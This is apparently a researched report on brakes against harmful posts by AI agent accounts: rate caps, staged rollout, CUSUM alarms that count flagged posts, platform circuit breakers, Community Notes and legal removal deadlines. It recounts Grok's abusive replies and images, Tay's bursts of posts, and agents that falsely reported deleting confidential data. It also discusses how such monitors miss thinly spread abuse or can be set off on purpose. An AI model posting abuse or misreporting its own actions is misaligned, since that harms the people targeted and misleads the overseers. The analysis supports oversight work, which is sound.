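An hourly cap on posts lowers the number of harmful posts per hour, and exposure falls in proportion, but it doesn't help anyone notice or stop an incident sooner. In elizaOS, an open-source toolkit for building agents, automatic posting on X is off by default. Once the operator turns it on, the agent waits 90 to 180 minutes between posts, or 8 to 16 posts a day. Implexa's *cp8 moltbook*, a copy of Moltbook's instructions to agents, gives a limit of one post per 30 minutes, or one per two hours for agents less than a day old.

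The interval in elizaOS does not seem to cover replies, where Tay and Grok did most of their damage. By default, the program can process ten tweets every two minutes, or 300 an hour. A cap on replies is harder to set for an account that answers whoever tags it. A cap below the account's usual peak leaves some people unanswered, but a higher one allows harmful replies to go out as fast as the account normally replies at its busiest. Even a high cap would have limited Tay's accidental return, when the account repeated one sentence several times a second.

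Operators can also test an update on a small share of replies. Software companies often release updates this way, but there seems to be no public record of anyone doing it for an agent account. If xAI had applied the July update to 1% of Grok's replies for 16 hours, it would have done about as much harm as ten minutes at full volume. The operator has to count flags for the new version separately, because problems are easy to miss in the account's overall figures. In a 1% trial, if 5% of the new version's replies were abusive, the abusive share of all replies would rise only from 0.09% to 0.14%.

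Gradual release delays fixes as well as faults from reaching users, and it doesn't protect against users attacking a version that has been running for weeks. Testing before release can also miss such attacks, because testers may not think of what users will try. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked whether xAI's tests before its 2025 updates had shown any warning signs, and which checks on prompt changes it had introduced after the May incident.

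### An alarm that counts flags

xAI says in its framework that it has real-time alerts for when a measurement crosses a threshold and that it monitors public comments on X. The company then investigates and may "temporarily fully shut down" a system, so someone still has to decide to halt it. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes statistical alarms that could trigger a fallback, human review or the suspension of a feature. An alarm that automatically halts a public account still seems to be only a proposal.

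The simplest rule would be to stop the account after several flagged posts in a row, but this works badly when harmful posts are scattered among harmless ones. If the classifier flags 5% of posts in an incident, it takes about 170,000 posts on average to get four flags in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested a similar rule on the tokens within a single text. Requiring up to 64 consecutive flags did not make the first alarm come any earlier, because the alarm could not sound until the run was complete.

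The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up scattered flags instead. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as a running total W, which starts at zero and changes after each observation:

W = max(0, W + log(probability in an incident / probability normally))

The probabilities are those of the latest observed result, here a flag or no flag. The account halts when W crosses a threshold.

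Suppose the classifier normally flags 0.09% of posts, as Detoxify did with Grok's replies, and 5% during an incident. A flag is then about 56 times as likely during an incident, so each flagged post adds 4.02, the natural logarithm of that ratio, to the total. An unflagged post is slightly less likely during an incident (95%, compared with 99.91%), so it subtracts 0.05. In normal times, the total stays near zero, and about 80 unflagged posts cancel out a single flag.

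During an incident, the total rises by an average of 0.05 × 4.02 − 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.153 per post. A threshold of 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, keeps false alarms to at most about one per million posts. Dividing 13.8 by 0.153 gives a delay of roughly 90 posts, four or five of them flagged. The second row of the table uses a classifier that flags 1% of normal posts:

| Normally flagged | Each flag adds | Average posts to alarm | Time at 100 posts a minute |
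|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 4.02 | About 90 | Under 1 minute |
| 1% | 1.61 | About 330 | Under 4 minutes |

Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute. The alarm's delays are averages, and some incidents would take considerably longer to trigger it. If the assumptions hold, though, the delays can hardly be improved. Xie and colleagues explain that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

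Grok posts a million replies in about three days, so one false alarm per million posts would mean one about every three days. Raising the threshold to 18.5 would reduce false alarms to about one a year at that rate and add only about 30 posts to the delay. A higher threshold hurt detection more when *KAISEN* (2026) tried CUSUM on real data from models that predict patients' risk of disease. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also reduced the number of real shifts detected from 41 of 48 to 38 and roughly doubled the average delay for detected shifts.

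### How the alarm can fail

The calculation assumes that the classifier scores every post. If the operator scores only one post in ten to save money, the alarm takes ten times as many posts. If the classifier crashes, a badly written program may count unscored posts as clean. An alarm that relies on human reviewers is slower still because they can label only a small share of posts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplemented a few human labels with a second AI model's judgments. In one test on a question-answering model, the alarm took about 500 steps on average, with a target false-alarm rate of 15%.

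A second assumption is that posts are independent. Xie points out that language models' outputs are not, because earlier exchanges shape later ones. A user who gets Grok to play a foul-mouthed character may draw several flagged replies in quick succession, and four in a row are enough to trigger the halt in the first example. A group of users could deliberately shut down the account this way. Counting at most one flag per user or thread would make that harder, but it would delay the alarm when real abuse comes from a few long threads.

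The classifier must also detect enough of the harmful posts. With the settings in the first row, the total rises on average only if the classifier flags more than about 1.2% of posts. If 5% of posts are harmful but the classifier catches only a fifth of them, it flags about 1.1% of all posts. The total then tends to fall, and the alarm goes off only if enough flags happen to cluster together. An antisemitic meme with no crude words could get past both the check before posting and the alarm.

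The share of abusive replies in an incident may also be much lower than 5%. An earlier rough estimate for July 2025 assumed that one in 400 of Grok's replies was abusive. Even if the classifier caught them all, the flagged share would rise only to 0.34%, far below 1.2%. An alarm tuned to this smaller rise would need about 6,800 posts, or half an hour at Grok's rate, by which time about 17 abusive replies would be online. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses the same test to detect when AI services get worse, gives the general rule that halving a small shift roughly quadruples the delay.

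The more sensitive alarm is also easier to set off by accident, since a fad for profane jokes could raise the normal rate from 0.09% to 0.34%. The operator could let the baseline follow recent posts, but the alarm may then miss a slow decline. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a group of agents in which one gradually went bad. An alarm with a fixed baseline kept going off as the agents learned normally. An alarm that used the previous 200 rounds as its baseline caught an agent that went bad over 10 rounds, but mostly stayed silent when the change took 800. Helm and colleagues suspect that no monitor can avoid this trade-off.

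The calculation therefore can't show that a CUSUM alarm would have caught Grok's abuse in July, but it does show that counting flags need not be the slow step for a busy account with a suitable classifier. Even the alarm tuned to one abusive reply in 400 would go off in about half an hour, whereas xAI left Grok running for at least three hours after noticing the problem.

### After the alarm

A short holding queue can make up for the alarm's delay. If an account produces 100 posts a minute and holds each for five minutes, the alarm in either row of the table would usually go off before the first harmful post appeared. The program could then discard everything in the queue, including harmful posts that the classifier had missed. Grok takes a median of 2.7 minutes to answer, so the hold would nearly triple the wait. Many users would probably tolerate that, since most tag Grok hours after a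 thread has begun. elizaOS's *Developer guide* describes a queue for outgoing posts, apparently meant to respect rate limits rather than to give anyone time to cancel posts.

The alarm could also put the account into a reduced mode instead of stopping it. False alarms would then be less disruptive, so the operator could set a more sensitive threshold. Grok's temporary switch to image replies was one such mode. Another would be to answer only people who tag the account, as X already requires of replies sent through its pay-per-use developer service. This restriction would not have helped with Grok, because users were tagging it to get abusive replies. A reduced mode has to switch off whatever is failing, and a count of flags does not identify what that is. When the cause is unclear, a full halt is safer, and only a person should be able to lift it, since Tay came back online during a test.

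Bulk deletion removes posts that are already online, but platforms limit how fast a program can delete. X allows 300 new posts per three hours and 50 deletions per 15 minutes. An account that posted at the maximum rate for 16 hours would have 1,600 posts, which would take eight hours to delete.

Deleting the newest posts first prevents far more views than deleting the oldest first. With the worked example's 500 views per post and half-life of one hour, deleting the newest first would prevent about 48,000 views. Deleting the oldest first would prevent fewer than 600, because the newest posts would get nearly all their views before they were deleted.

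Under Mastodon's default *Rate limits*, an account can make 300 requests of any kind in five minutes but only 30 deletions in half an hour, so clearing a five-minute burst of posts could take five hours. Under Bluesky's *Rate limits*, each account gets 5,000 points an hour, and creating a post uses three points while deleting one uses one. But an account that has used all its points on posting presumably has to wait before it can delete anything.

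Deactivating the whole account is probably faster where the platform allows it, though this also hides the harmless posts. Either way, a person should check from another account that the posts are gone. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

### Accounts that seldom post

An account that posts twice a day would take 45 days to make the 90 posts that the alarm needs on average. Even if every post were harmful and the classifier caught them all, the fourth flagged post would come a day and a half after the first. The sample bot in Bluesky's guide for developers posts every three hours and would need 11 days to reach 90 posts. An hourly cap has no effect on such accounts, and they post too little for an operator to test an update on a small share of their posts.

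Only a check before posting helps much for these accounts, whether a program or a person does it. A classifier that looks for crude language might have let through MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh. A second AI model could instead read each draft and, if it accuses a named person of something, hold it until the operator has looked at it.

With so few posts, the check can be slow and overcautious. If it wrongly held one draft in ten, the operator of an account that posts twice a day would have to review one every five days. The same check on Grok would hold about 1,300 replies an hour.

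## Brakes a platform can apply to spreading posts

A platform can slow harmful posts by any account, even if the account's operator has installed no brakes. It can also see how fast each post is spreading. It can reduce a post's distribution while someone reviews it, or show a correction underneath.

### The viral circuit breaker

A viral circuit breaker is a rule that stops a platform from promoting an unusually fast-spreading post until someone has reviewed it. The law professor Ellen Goodman proposed it in 2020, when false claims about Covid-19 were spreading faster than moderators could act on them. One video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a cure got 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours before platforms removed it.

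*Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* (Goodman, 2020) proposes that platforms pause sharing of a post once it gets 100,000 interactions within 12 hours. The pause is modeled on the New York Stock Exchange, which halts trading for 15 minutes when prices fall by 7%. People could still view the post, but anyone who tried to share it would see a message that it was under review. Moderators would then either remove the post or let sharing resume.

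Goodman chose the threshold by examining the 300 top-performing new posts from public Facebook pages and finding where the biggest began to far outperform the others. Only about one post in 10,000 would reach it. Goodman concedes it would often be too high, especially for posts from untrustworthy sites.

Facebook was piloting a circuit breaker in August 2020, according to a news report that Goodman cites. By then, WhatsApp had limited how often users could forward messages, which slows all forwarded messages equally and needs no reviewer. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) models a circuit breaker based on reach alone, in which no post can get more than a fixed number of engagements without a moderator's approval.

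### Choosing a trigger

A trigger applied to each post separately would miss most agent accounts. Each post by the account in the worked example gets 500 views, and Grok's replies averaged 147 views. None of these posts or replies would come near 100,000 interactions, but the example account's posts get 800,000 views in total.

A platform could instead add up the views of all an account's recent posts. With a threshold of 10,000 views, the breaker would pause the example account after about 50 minutes and 83 posts. That threshold would be useless for Grok, whose replies got roughly 1.9 million views an hour when nothing was wrong. A large account therefore needs a threshold based on its own usual traffic.

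Even then, the breaker would catch only some failures. In July 2025, Grok's abusive replies mostly replaced harmless ones, so its total views may have barely changed. The following winter, the number of images it posted rose about 14-fold in nine days, which would almost certainly have set off a volume trigger. It is less certain that a review would have led to a restriction, since X's head of product was celebrating record engagement at the time.

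Fact-checking replies from users are another possible trigger. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of posts that later received a correction from X's users had a fact-checking reply within two hours, but so did 79% of posts for which nobody had requested or written a correction. The number of such replies distinguishes the two groups better than the presence of one. By the time a correction was typically written, the corrected posts had a median of 15.5 fact-checking replies, compared with four for the others.

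### Simulated brakes on election rumors

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated circuit breakers alongside other measures. They identified 430 false or misleading stories in 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election, then picked out periods when a story spread rapidly. Their model fitted 454 of these periods, covering about 10 million posts.

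The model advances in steps of five minutes:

expected posts in the next step = exp(α + βv)

Here α sets the baseline rate of posting, v is the story's "virality" (roughly, how visible it is on Twitter), and β is how strongly virality affects posting. Virality fades over time, but each step adds to it the logarithm of the combined follower count of everyone who has just posted. A post by someone with a million followers can therefore lead to many more posts.

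The researchers ran the fitted model with and without each measure and compared the total number of posts:

| Simulated measure | Fewer posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts on the story after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove all posts on the story after 4 hours | 56% |
| Circuit breaker that cuts virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45% |
| Nudges that reduce sharing by 10% | 26% |
| Nudges that reduce sharing by 20% | 40% |
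| Ban 1,504 accounts that had gone by early 2021 | 30% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 13% |
| Modest combination | 53% |
| Stronger combination | 63% |

Nudges are prompts such as a reminder to consider accuracy before sharing. The 30% figure for existing bans is outside the paper's own uncertainty range of 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

In the simulation, a circuit breaker that cuts v by 10% achieves four fifths as much as removing everything at the same moment. The effect is this large because v sits inside an exponential. If βv is 5, a 10% cut lowers it to 4.5, and the expected number of posts in the next step falls by 39%. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a platform could get this result by showing a story to 10% fewer people.

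Removal after four hours prevents more than half of the posts about a story because the story outlasts any one tweet about it. A tweet with the median half-life of 80 minutes has already had seven eighths of its views after four hours. So Bak-Coleman and colleagues' results are most relevant once people have started repeating an agent's false claim. While the agent's account is the only one posting the claim, the platform can suspend that account.

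The modest combination applies a circuit breaker to only 5% of cases, after two hours, and later removes a fifth of those. If the cases are selected at random, these two steps can prevent only about 5% of posts on average. Most of the 53% must then come from the 10% nudge and the bans, which work without anyone spotting each story in time.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not test these measures on Twitter. Their model reproduces the total number of posts well (10.8 million simulated, 10.4 million observed), but this shows only that it describes what happened without the new measures. Twitter may already have been using some of them. The model also leaves out stories driven by heavy news coverage and does not account for users responding to a brake by posting screenshots. Its results are measured in posts, which are only a stand-in for views.

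The measures rank differently in other simulations. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026), nudges that dissuaded half of the people about to endorse a conspiracy theory reduced spread by about 73%. Hiding posts or temporarily blocking users was less efficient, because in that model people who had adopted one theory were already more susceptible to others. *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks* modelled a rumor linking 5G to the coronavirus and found that fact-checking worked well only early on, while deletion was moderately effective and depended less on timing.

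### How a community note becomes visible

Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, has been in use long enough for researchers to measure its effects. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

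Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the calculation. The system converts ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and models each one as

predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is a constant for all ratings. If only one political side likes a note, the last term absorbs most of the praise. The note's helpfulness score is what remains, and it must reach at least 0.40. X recalculates the scores every hour, then holds a successful note back briefly before showing it. The note can still lose its place for two weeks after someone writes it.

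The system also pulls every note's score towards zero, as if each had received about nine extra ratings of zero. A note that raters score 0.6 higher than the other terms predict needs 18 ratings to be shown, and one that they score 0.5 higher needs 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that lacked only a high enough score and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many of these would never have received enough, since 44% of those at least six months old got no further usable ratings after the first day.

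About 9% of notes are ever shown, on average 26 hours after the post. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Crises are especially difficult, and VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the think tank Demos that notes were largely invisible to users during the UK riots of summer 2024.

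Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already shown. When Laprevotte replayed past ratings, this rule chose three quarters of the notes that X had shown, typically 0.9 hours sooner than X did, and about 36,000 notes that X had not shown. If a post has a half-life of six hours, showing a note 0.9 hours sooner increases the spread it could still prevent by about a tenth. X has not tried the rule on live posts.

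### The effect of a note, before and after its delay

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that both had spread in the same way up to that point. Any later difference is their estimate of the note's effect:

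| Reduction in | After the note appears | Over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

A note reduces endorsements of a post much more than it reduces views. It may also change what viewers believe, in which case its benefit is larger than the 5.5% drop in views suggests. But it is a weak way to reduce exposure. In the worked example, a 5.5% reduction would prevent 44,000 of the 800,000 views, fewer than halting the account one hour sooner would prevent.

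In practice the reduction would be far smaller, because few of those posts would get a note. Noted posts in the study would have averaged 2.89 million views without their notes, whereas the median Grok reply has 20 views and is unlikely to attract even ten raters.

The earlier a note appeared, the more it achieved. Slaughter and colleagues divided the noted posts into four equal groups:

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts afterwards | Fewer reposts in total |
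|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

When the note appeared, about half of the reposts were still to come in the fastest group, 28% in the next and 11% in the third (the last column divided by the middle one). In the slowest group, views then grew 13.6% more than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

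A larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), estimates a greater reduction in later reposts, 61.2% across 237,180 posts. Much of the difference is probably due to the period studied, since the data run to June 2024 and the effect grew over time. According to Slaughter and colleagues, the larger study's monthly estimates for spring 2023 were between 46% and 55%.

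The preprint of that study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, reports that notes became visible a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 61.4 hours after the post. Posts that received a visible note had an average half-life of 6.25 hours, so the median delay is nearly three half-lives. If reposting declines exponentially, only 13% of reposts remain at that point, and preventing 61.2% of those reduces the total by about 8%. Slaughter and colleagues' figure of 11.6% is somewhat higher, perhaps because real reposting declines more slowly than an exponential curve. A note that appeared at the half-life would prevent about 31% of all reposts.

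Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues' university reports that notes made deletion 94.3% more likely. That effect may not hold for agent accounts, whose operators may never read the note.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI programs that propose Community Notes on posts, which human volunteers still rate. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that in the first seven months, X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of those written by people. Raters who disliked an AI note most often said that the post did not need one, and some AI notes had fact-checked jokes.

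At first, notes by AI writers often came late. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Raters across the political spectrum preferred its notes on average, but on posts that received both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes came first. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it as possibly misleading.

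X has since loosened this restriction for AI writers with a good record. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the note-writing program that X's team runs. It wrote 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Candidate posts from the broadest feed had a median age of about three hours when the feed supplied them, compared with ten hours for the narrowest.

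*Better with Experience* (2026) points out that writing notes faster does not speed up rating. R Street Institute found that AI notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict and human notes 6.3. If finding a post took three hours and rating the note took six, the note would appear after nine hours, or about 1.5 half-lives. On the same assumptions as before, it would then prevent 22% of the post's reposts instead of 8%. This estimate is rough because medians do not strictly add up and the nine hours include no time for writing. Miller and colleagues do not report how long after a post their notes appear.

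Relying on a few AI writers carries risks. X's program uses Grok models, so if Grok's account posts something false, another version of Grok may propose the correction, and it could miss the error for the same reason the first one made it. Human raters can reject a bad note, but they have nothing to rate if no note is proposed. People may also be writing fewer notes because they can ask Grok instead. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a substantial fall in proposed notes after Grok's introduction, though it does not show that Grok caused it.

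### The cost to true and urgent news

Any brake triggered by speed will also slow true posts that spread quickly, including evacuation warnings and eyewitness reports. Platforms cannot tell whether a story is true from how it spreads, as Ugander argued about long chains of retweets. Community Notes largely avoid this problem because volunteers judge a post's content, but doing so also makes the notes slow to appear.

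Goodman replies that the pause is temporary, affects very few posts and still lets people view them. How much this helps depends on how long the review takes. Suppose a pause stops all views of a post while interest keeps fading at its usual rate, with a half-life of 80 minutes. A true post would then lose 41% of its remaining views during a one-hour review, while a false post would lose all of them because reviewers remove it.

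The pause is worthwhile only when more than 29% of the paused posts are false, assuming that a view of a true post does as much good as a view of a false one does harm. With a 15-minute review, this threshold falls to 11%. The threshold would be much higher during a flood or a shooting, when a delayed warning can lead to deaths.

The stock exchange limits the disruption from its circuit breaker by reopening trading automatically. A platform could also lift its pauses automatically, but a false post would then start spreading again if reviewers were too busy to check it in time. Letting verified emergency services bypass the breaker would keep official warnings from being delayed, but it would not help the first witness to post about an emergency.

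### A stricter threshold for agent accounts

A platform could reduce this drawback by setting a lower threshold for accounts that declare themselves to be agents. Posts by people would spread as before, and few agents witness events firsthand. This idea still needs testing, because neither Goodman's proposal nor Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulation treats agents differently from people.

The number of reviews looks manageable. With a threshold of 1,000 views within half an hour, about 65 of Grok's replies would need review each hour if they passed it as often as the tweets in Pfeffer and colleagues' sample. At two minutes each, that would occupy two or three reviewers at a time. They would still miss abuse spread thinly over thousands of replies, so the platform would also need an account-level trigger.

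A stricter rule for declared agents gives operators a reason not to declare them. X's rules for AI note writers could be adapted to make declaring more attractive. A new writer has to pass quality checks on 50 notes before volunteers see its work. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, as a share of the notes counted. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. A declared agent account could similarly earn a higher threshold by posting harmlessly for some time.

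An agent's good record is weak evidence of how it will behave just after its instructions change. Grok had posted a huge number of mostly harmless replies before July 2025 and would probably have earned a generous threshold just before it failed. The platform could return an agent to the strict threshold after every update, provided the operator reports the update.

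## Removal deadlines set by law

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary, and a platform may find it cheaper to leave a harmful post online. Legal deadlines can make delay expensive, but most start only when someone reports a post or orders its removal.

### Four legal regimes

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Content covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | 1 hour | An authority's order | Terrorist content | Applies since June 2022 |
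| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown | Intimate images published without consent | Platform duties apply since 19 May 2026 |
| India's amended IT Rules | 3 hours | A court or government order | Unlawful content | Took effect on 20 February 2026 |
| India's amended IT Rules | 2 hours | A complaint from the person affected | Nudity, sexual acts, impersonation | Took effect on 20 February 2026 |
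| EU Digital Services Act | None fixed | A notice or other knowledge | Anything illegal | Applies in full since February 2024 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) sets the shortest deadline. A platform must remove a post throughout the EU within one hour of receiving a removal order, according to the form in the Malta Police Force's *Removal Order* (2026). A national authority must first find the post and send the order. The regulation covers material that incites terrorist acts, explains how to commit them or recruits for terrorist groups, according to the Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online*. This definition depends on what the material does, so AI-made posts presumably count.

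The regulation's text on EU Monitor requires an authority to explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending it a first removal order, except in emergencies. A platform new to the procedure therefore has at least 13 hours from first contact to remove the content. Platforms that systematically miss the one-hour deadline face penalties of up to 4% of their turnover.

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, which it calls "digital forgeries" (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). When the person shown asks, platforms have 48 hours to remove the image and any known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this deadline, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). The Act only covers images that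 show nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably excludes many of the bikini pictures Grok made.

India previously gave platforms 36 hours to obey an order and 24 hours to act on a complaint about nudity or impersonation. The complaint rule covers partial nudity and "artificially morphed images", so it may apply to pictures that the US Act does not cover. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

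The Digital Services Act covers any content that is illegal under EU or national law, however it was made. It requires platforms to handle notices "in a timely manner" and remove illegal content "expeditiously" (Truong et al.). A platform that knows of illegal content and is slow to act can become liable for it. The Act replaced stricter German and Austrian laws, which had given platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days for other illegal ones.

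All these removal duties fall on the platform that hosts a post, not on the operator of the agent that wrote it. The US criminal offence applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an image, but knowledge may be hard to prove against an operator who never saw it.

Many harmful posts by agents fall outside these laws. Grok's praise of Hitler may well have been illegal in Germany, but it was probably legal in the US, where the 48-hour deadline applies only to intimate images. Most of the manipulative rhetoric on Moltbook is probably legal everywhere.

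### The time before anyone complains

A deadline that starts with a notice does not shorten the time it takes to detect a post. Truong and colleagues estimate that posts TikTok removed as illegal terrorist content in 2024 had an expected lifetime of about eight days. TikTok did not necessarily break the one-hour rule, because the hour starts only when the platform receives an order, and it may have found many of these posts itself.

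Nonconsensual intimate images on TikTok had an expected lifetime of about six days. If five of those days passed before anyone reported the image, shortening the response time from one day to India's two-hour limit would cut the total by 15%, from 144 hours to 122.

Under the US Act, the detection delay depends largely on the victim, who has to discover the picture before requesting its removal. An authorized representative can make the request for her, according to Tech Policy Press. The victim might quickly notice a picture that Grok posts under her own photograph, but one that an agent posts elsewhere could stay up for months before she hears of it.

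### What a 24-hour deadline can prevent

Schneider and Rizoiu modelled how the harm that deletion prevents depends on a post's half-life and its age at removal. They measure harm by the number of harmful posts in a cascade, so their results are not directly comparable with reductions in views. Suppose each harmful post directly triggers n others on average, and a share q of those are still to come when the platform deletes it. Deletion then lowers n to n(1 − q). Since a cascade averages 1/(1 − n) posts, the share of harm prevented is

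harm prevented = nq / (1 − n(1 − q))

The half-life and the removal time T determine q:

q = (c / (c + T))^θ, where half-life = c(2^(1/θ) − 1)

Here c is 30 seconds, and θ describes how quickly people lose interest. These half-lives measure when follow-on posts appear.

Twitter is a fast example. Schneider and Rizoiu cite a half-life of 24 minutes for it, and their typical value of n for #climatescam is 0.75. With these values, 24% of a post's direct follow-on posts are still to come after 24 hours. Preventing those lowers n to 0.57 and the average cascade from four posts to 2.3, a reduction of 42%. The reduction compounds at each step of the chain, so in the model, deletion prevents a larger share of harm when posts are more contagious.

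For a slow example, they cite a half-life of 8.8 days for YouTube. The table applies the formula to both, with n = 0.75 throughout, and repeats the calculation for an exponential curve with the same half-lives:

| Time of removal | Fast, power law | Fast, exponential | Slow, power law | Slow, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 56% | 35% | 68% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 42% | Almost 0% | 64% | 73% |
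| 48 hours | 39% | Almost 0% | 62% | 72% |

Deletion can prevent at most 75% here, because the total includes the original post. For slow content, waiting two days instead of one hour lowers that share by only three to six percentage points, so a platform has time to review a post carefully. For fast content, a 24-hour deadline is either quite useful or nearly useless, depending on which curve is right.

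Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that deleting harmful posts within 24 hours can work even on Twitter. They treat 24 hours as the EU's deadline, although the Digital Services Act sets no such general limit. To prevent 20% of the harm, a platform could wait more than 24 hours to delete typical #climatescam posts, but only 2.2 hours for #americafirst posts, which triggered fewer other posts. They recommend that people who flag posts focus on those with n above 0.8, where deletion could prevent more than half the harm.

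These estimates are optimistic for a legal deadline. The model's 24 hours start when a post is published, so they include the time needed to detect it. The model also assumes that the platform deletes every harmful follow-on post 24 hours after it appears. If the platform deleted only the original, the reduction in the fast example would fall from 42% to 18%.

### How platforms respond to reports

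A platform's response can depend heavily on which law a report invokes. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues used ten new X accounts to post 50 AI-generated nude pictures of five invented women. They reported half of the pictures through X's form for nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright violations.

X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the other 25 in three weeks. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted the pictures reported for copyright, but took no action against the other five accounts.

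The most likely reason is that ignoring a valid copyright notice can make a platform liable for the infringement, which Techdirt (2026) calls "potentially ruinous". No federal law required platforms to remove intimate images at the time. Another possible explanation is that X's privacy form asks for official identification, which may have counted against reports involving invented women. But X never replied to those reports to ask for anything.

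X removed pictures of the same woman within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals may represent only about five separate decisions. The pictures averaged eight views each, and X may respond differently to images that many people have seen.

The audit also shows that pictures can stay online for weeks even when a platform responds quickly to reports. X acted within 25 hours of each copyright report, but the pictures were online for about 18 to 20 days because the team waited 17 to 19 days before reporting them, partly to give X a chance to find them itself. In an earlier test, X removed one picture but not an identical copy, even when the copy was on the same account.

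The US Act now requires platforms to look for identical copies, but an AI tool can make a slightly different picture each time. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* warns that victims could struggle to keep up because they have to request each removal.

Repeating the audit would show whether the 48-hour deadline has changed X's behavior, but no one seems to have published a repeat. The later study of Grok's images, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, ended two months before the deadline took effect.

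Evidence since then is mostly about procedures. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. These checks can show whether victims have somewhere to send a request, but not how long they wait for a response.

The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothes from people in photographs, because the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited victims to report platforms that had not acted after 48 hours. There seems to be no public record that the agency had sued a platform under the Act by early December, and no published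 data on how quickly platforms respond.

### Deepfake forums after the US law passed

The new law might also have discouraged people from making such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) tests for this effect on 4chan and two unnamed websites. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and the forum Mr. Deepfakes shut down a week later. The study treats the two events as one intervention.

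For each website, they compared the deepfake section with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections whose activity had closely tracked it before the intervention. Afterwards, activity rose above that of the mix on all three sites:

| Section | Extra posts a week |
|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 |

Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change. On 4chan, 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, coworker or classmate.

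Some users may have moved from Mr. Deepfakes to these sites. But that forum averaged only about 130 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), so its users would have had to become much more active to account for the whole increase. The timing also makes the cause less clear, because Website A's growth began in March, before the House vote, and 4chan had just come back from an 11-day outage.

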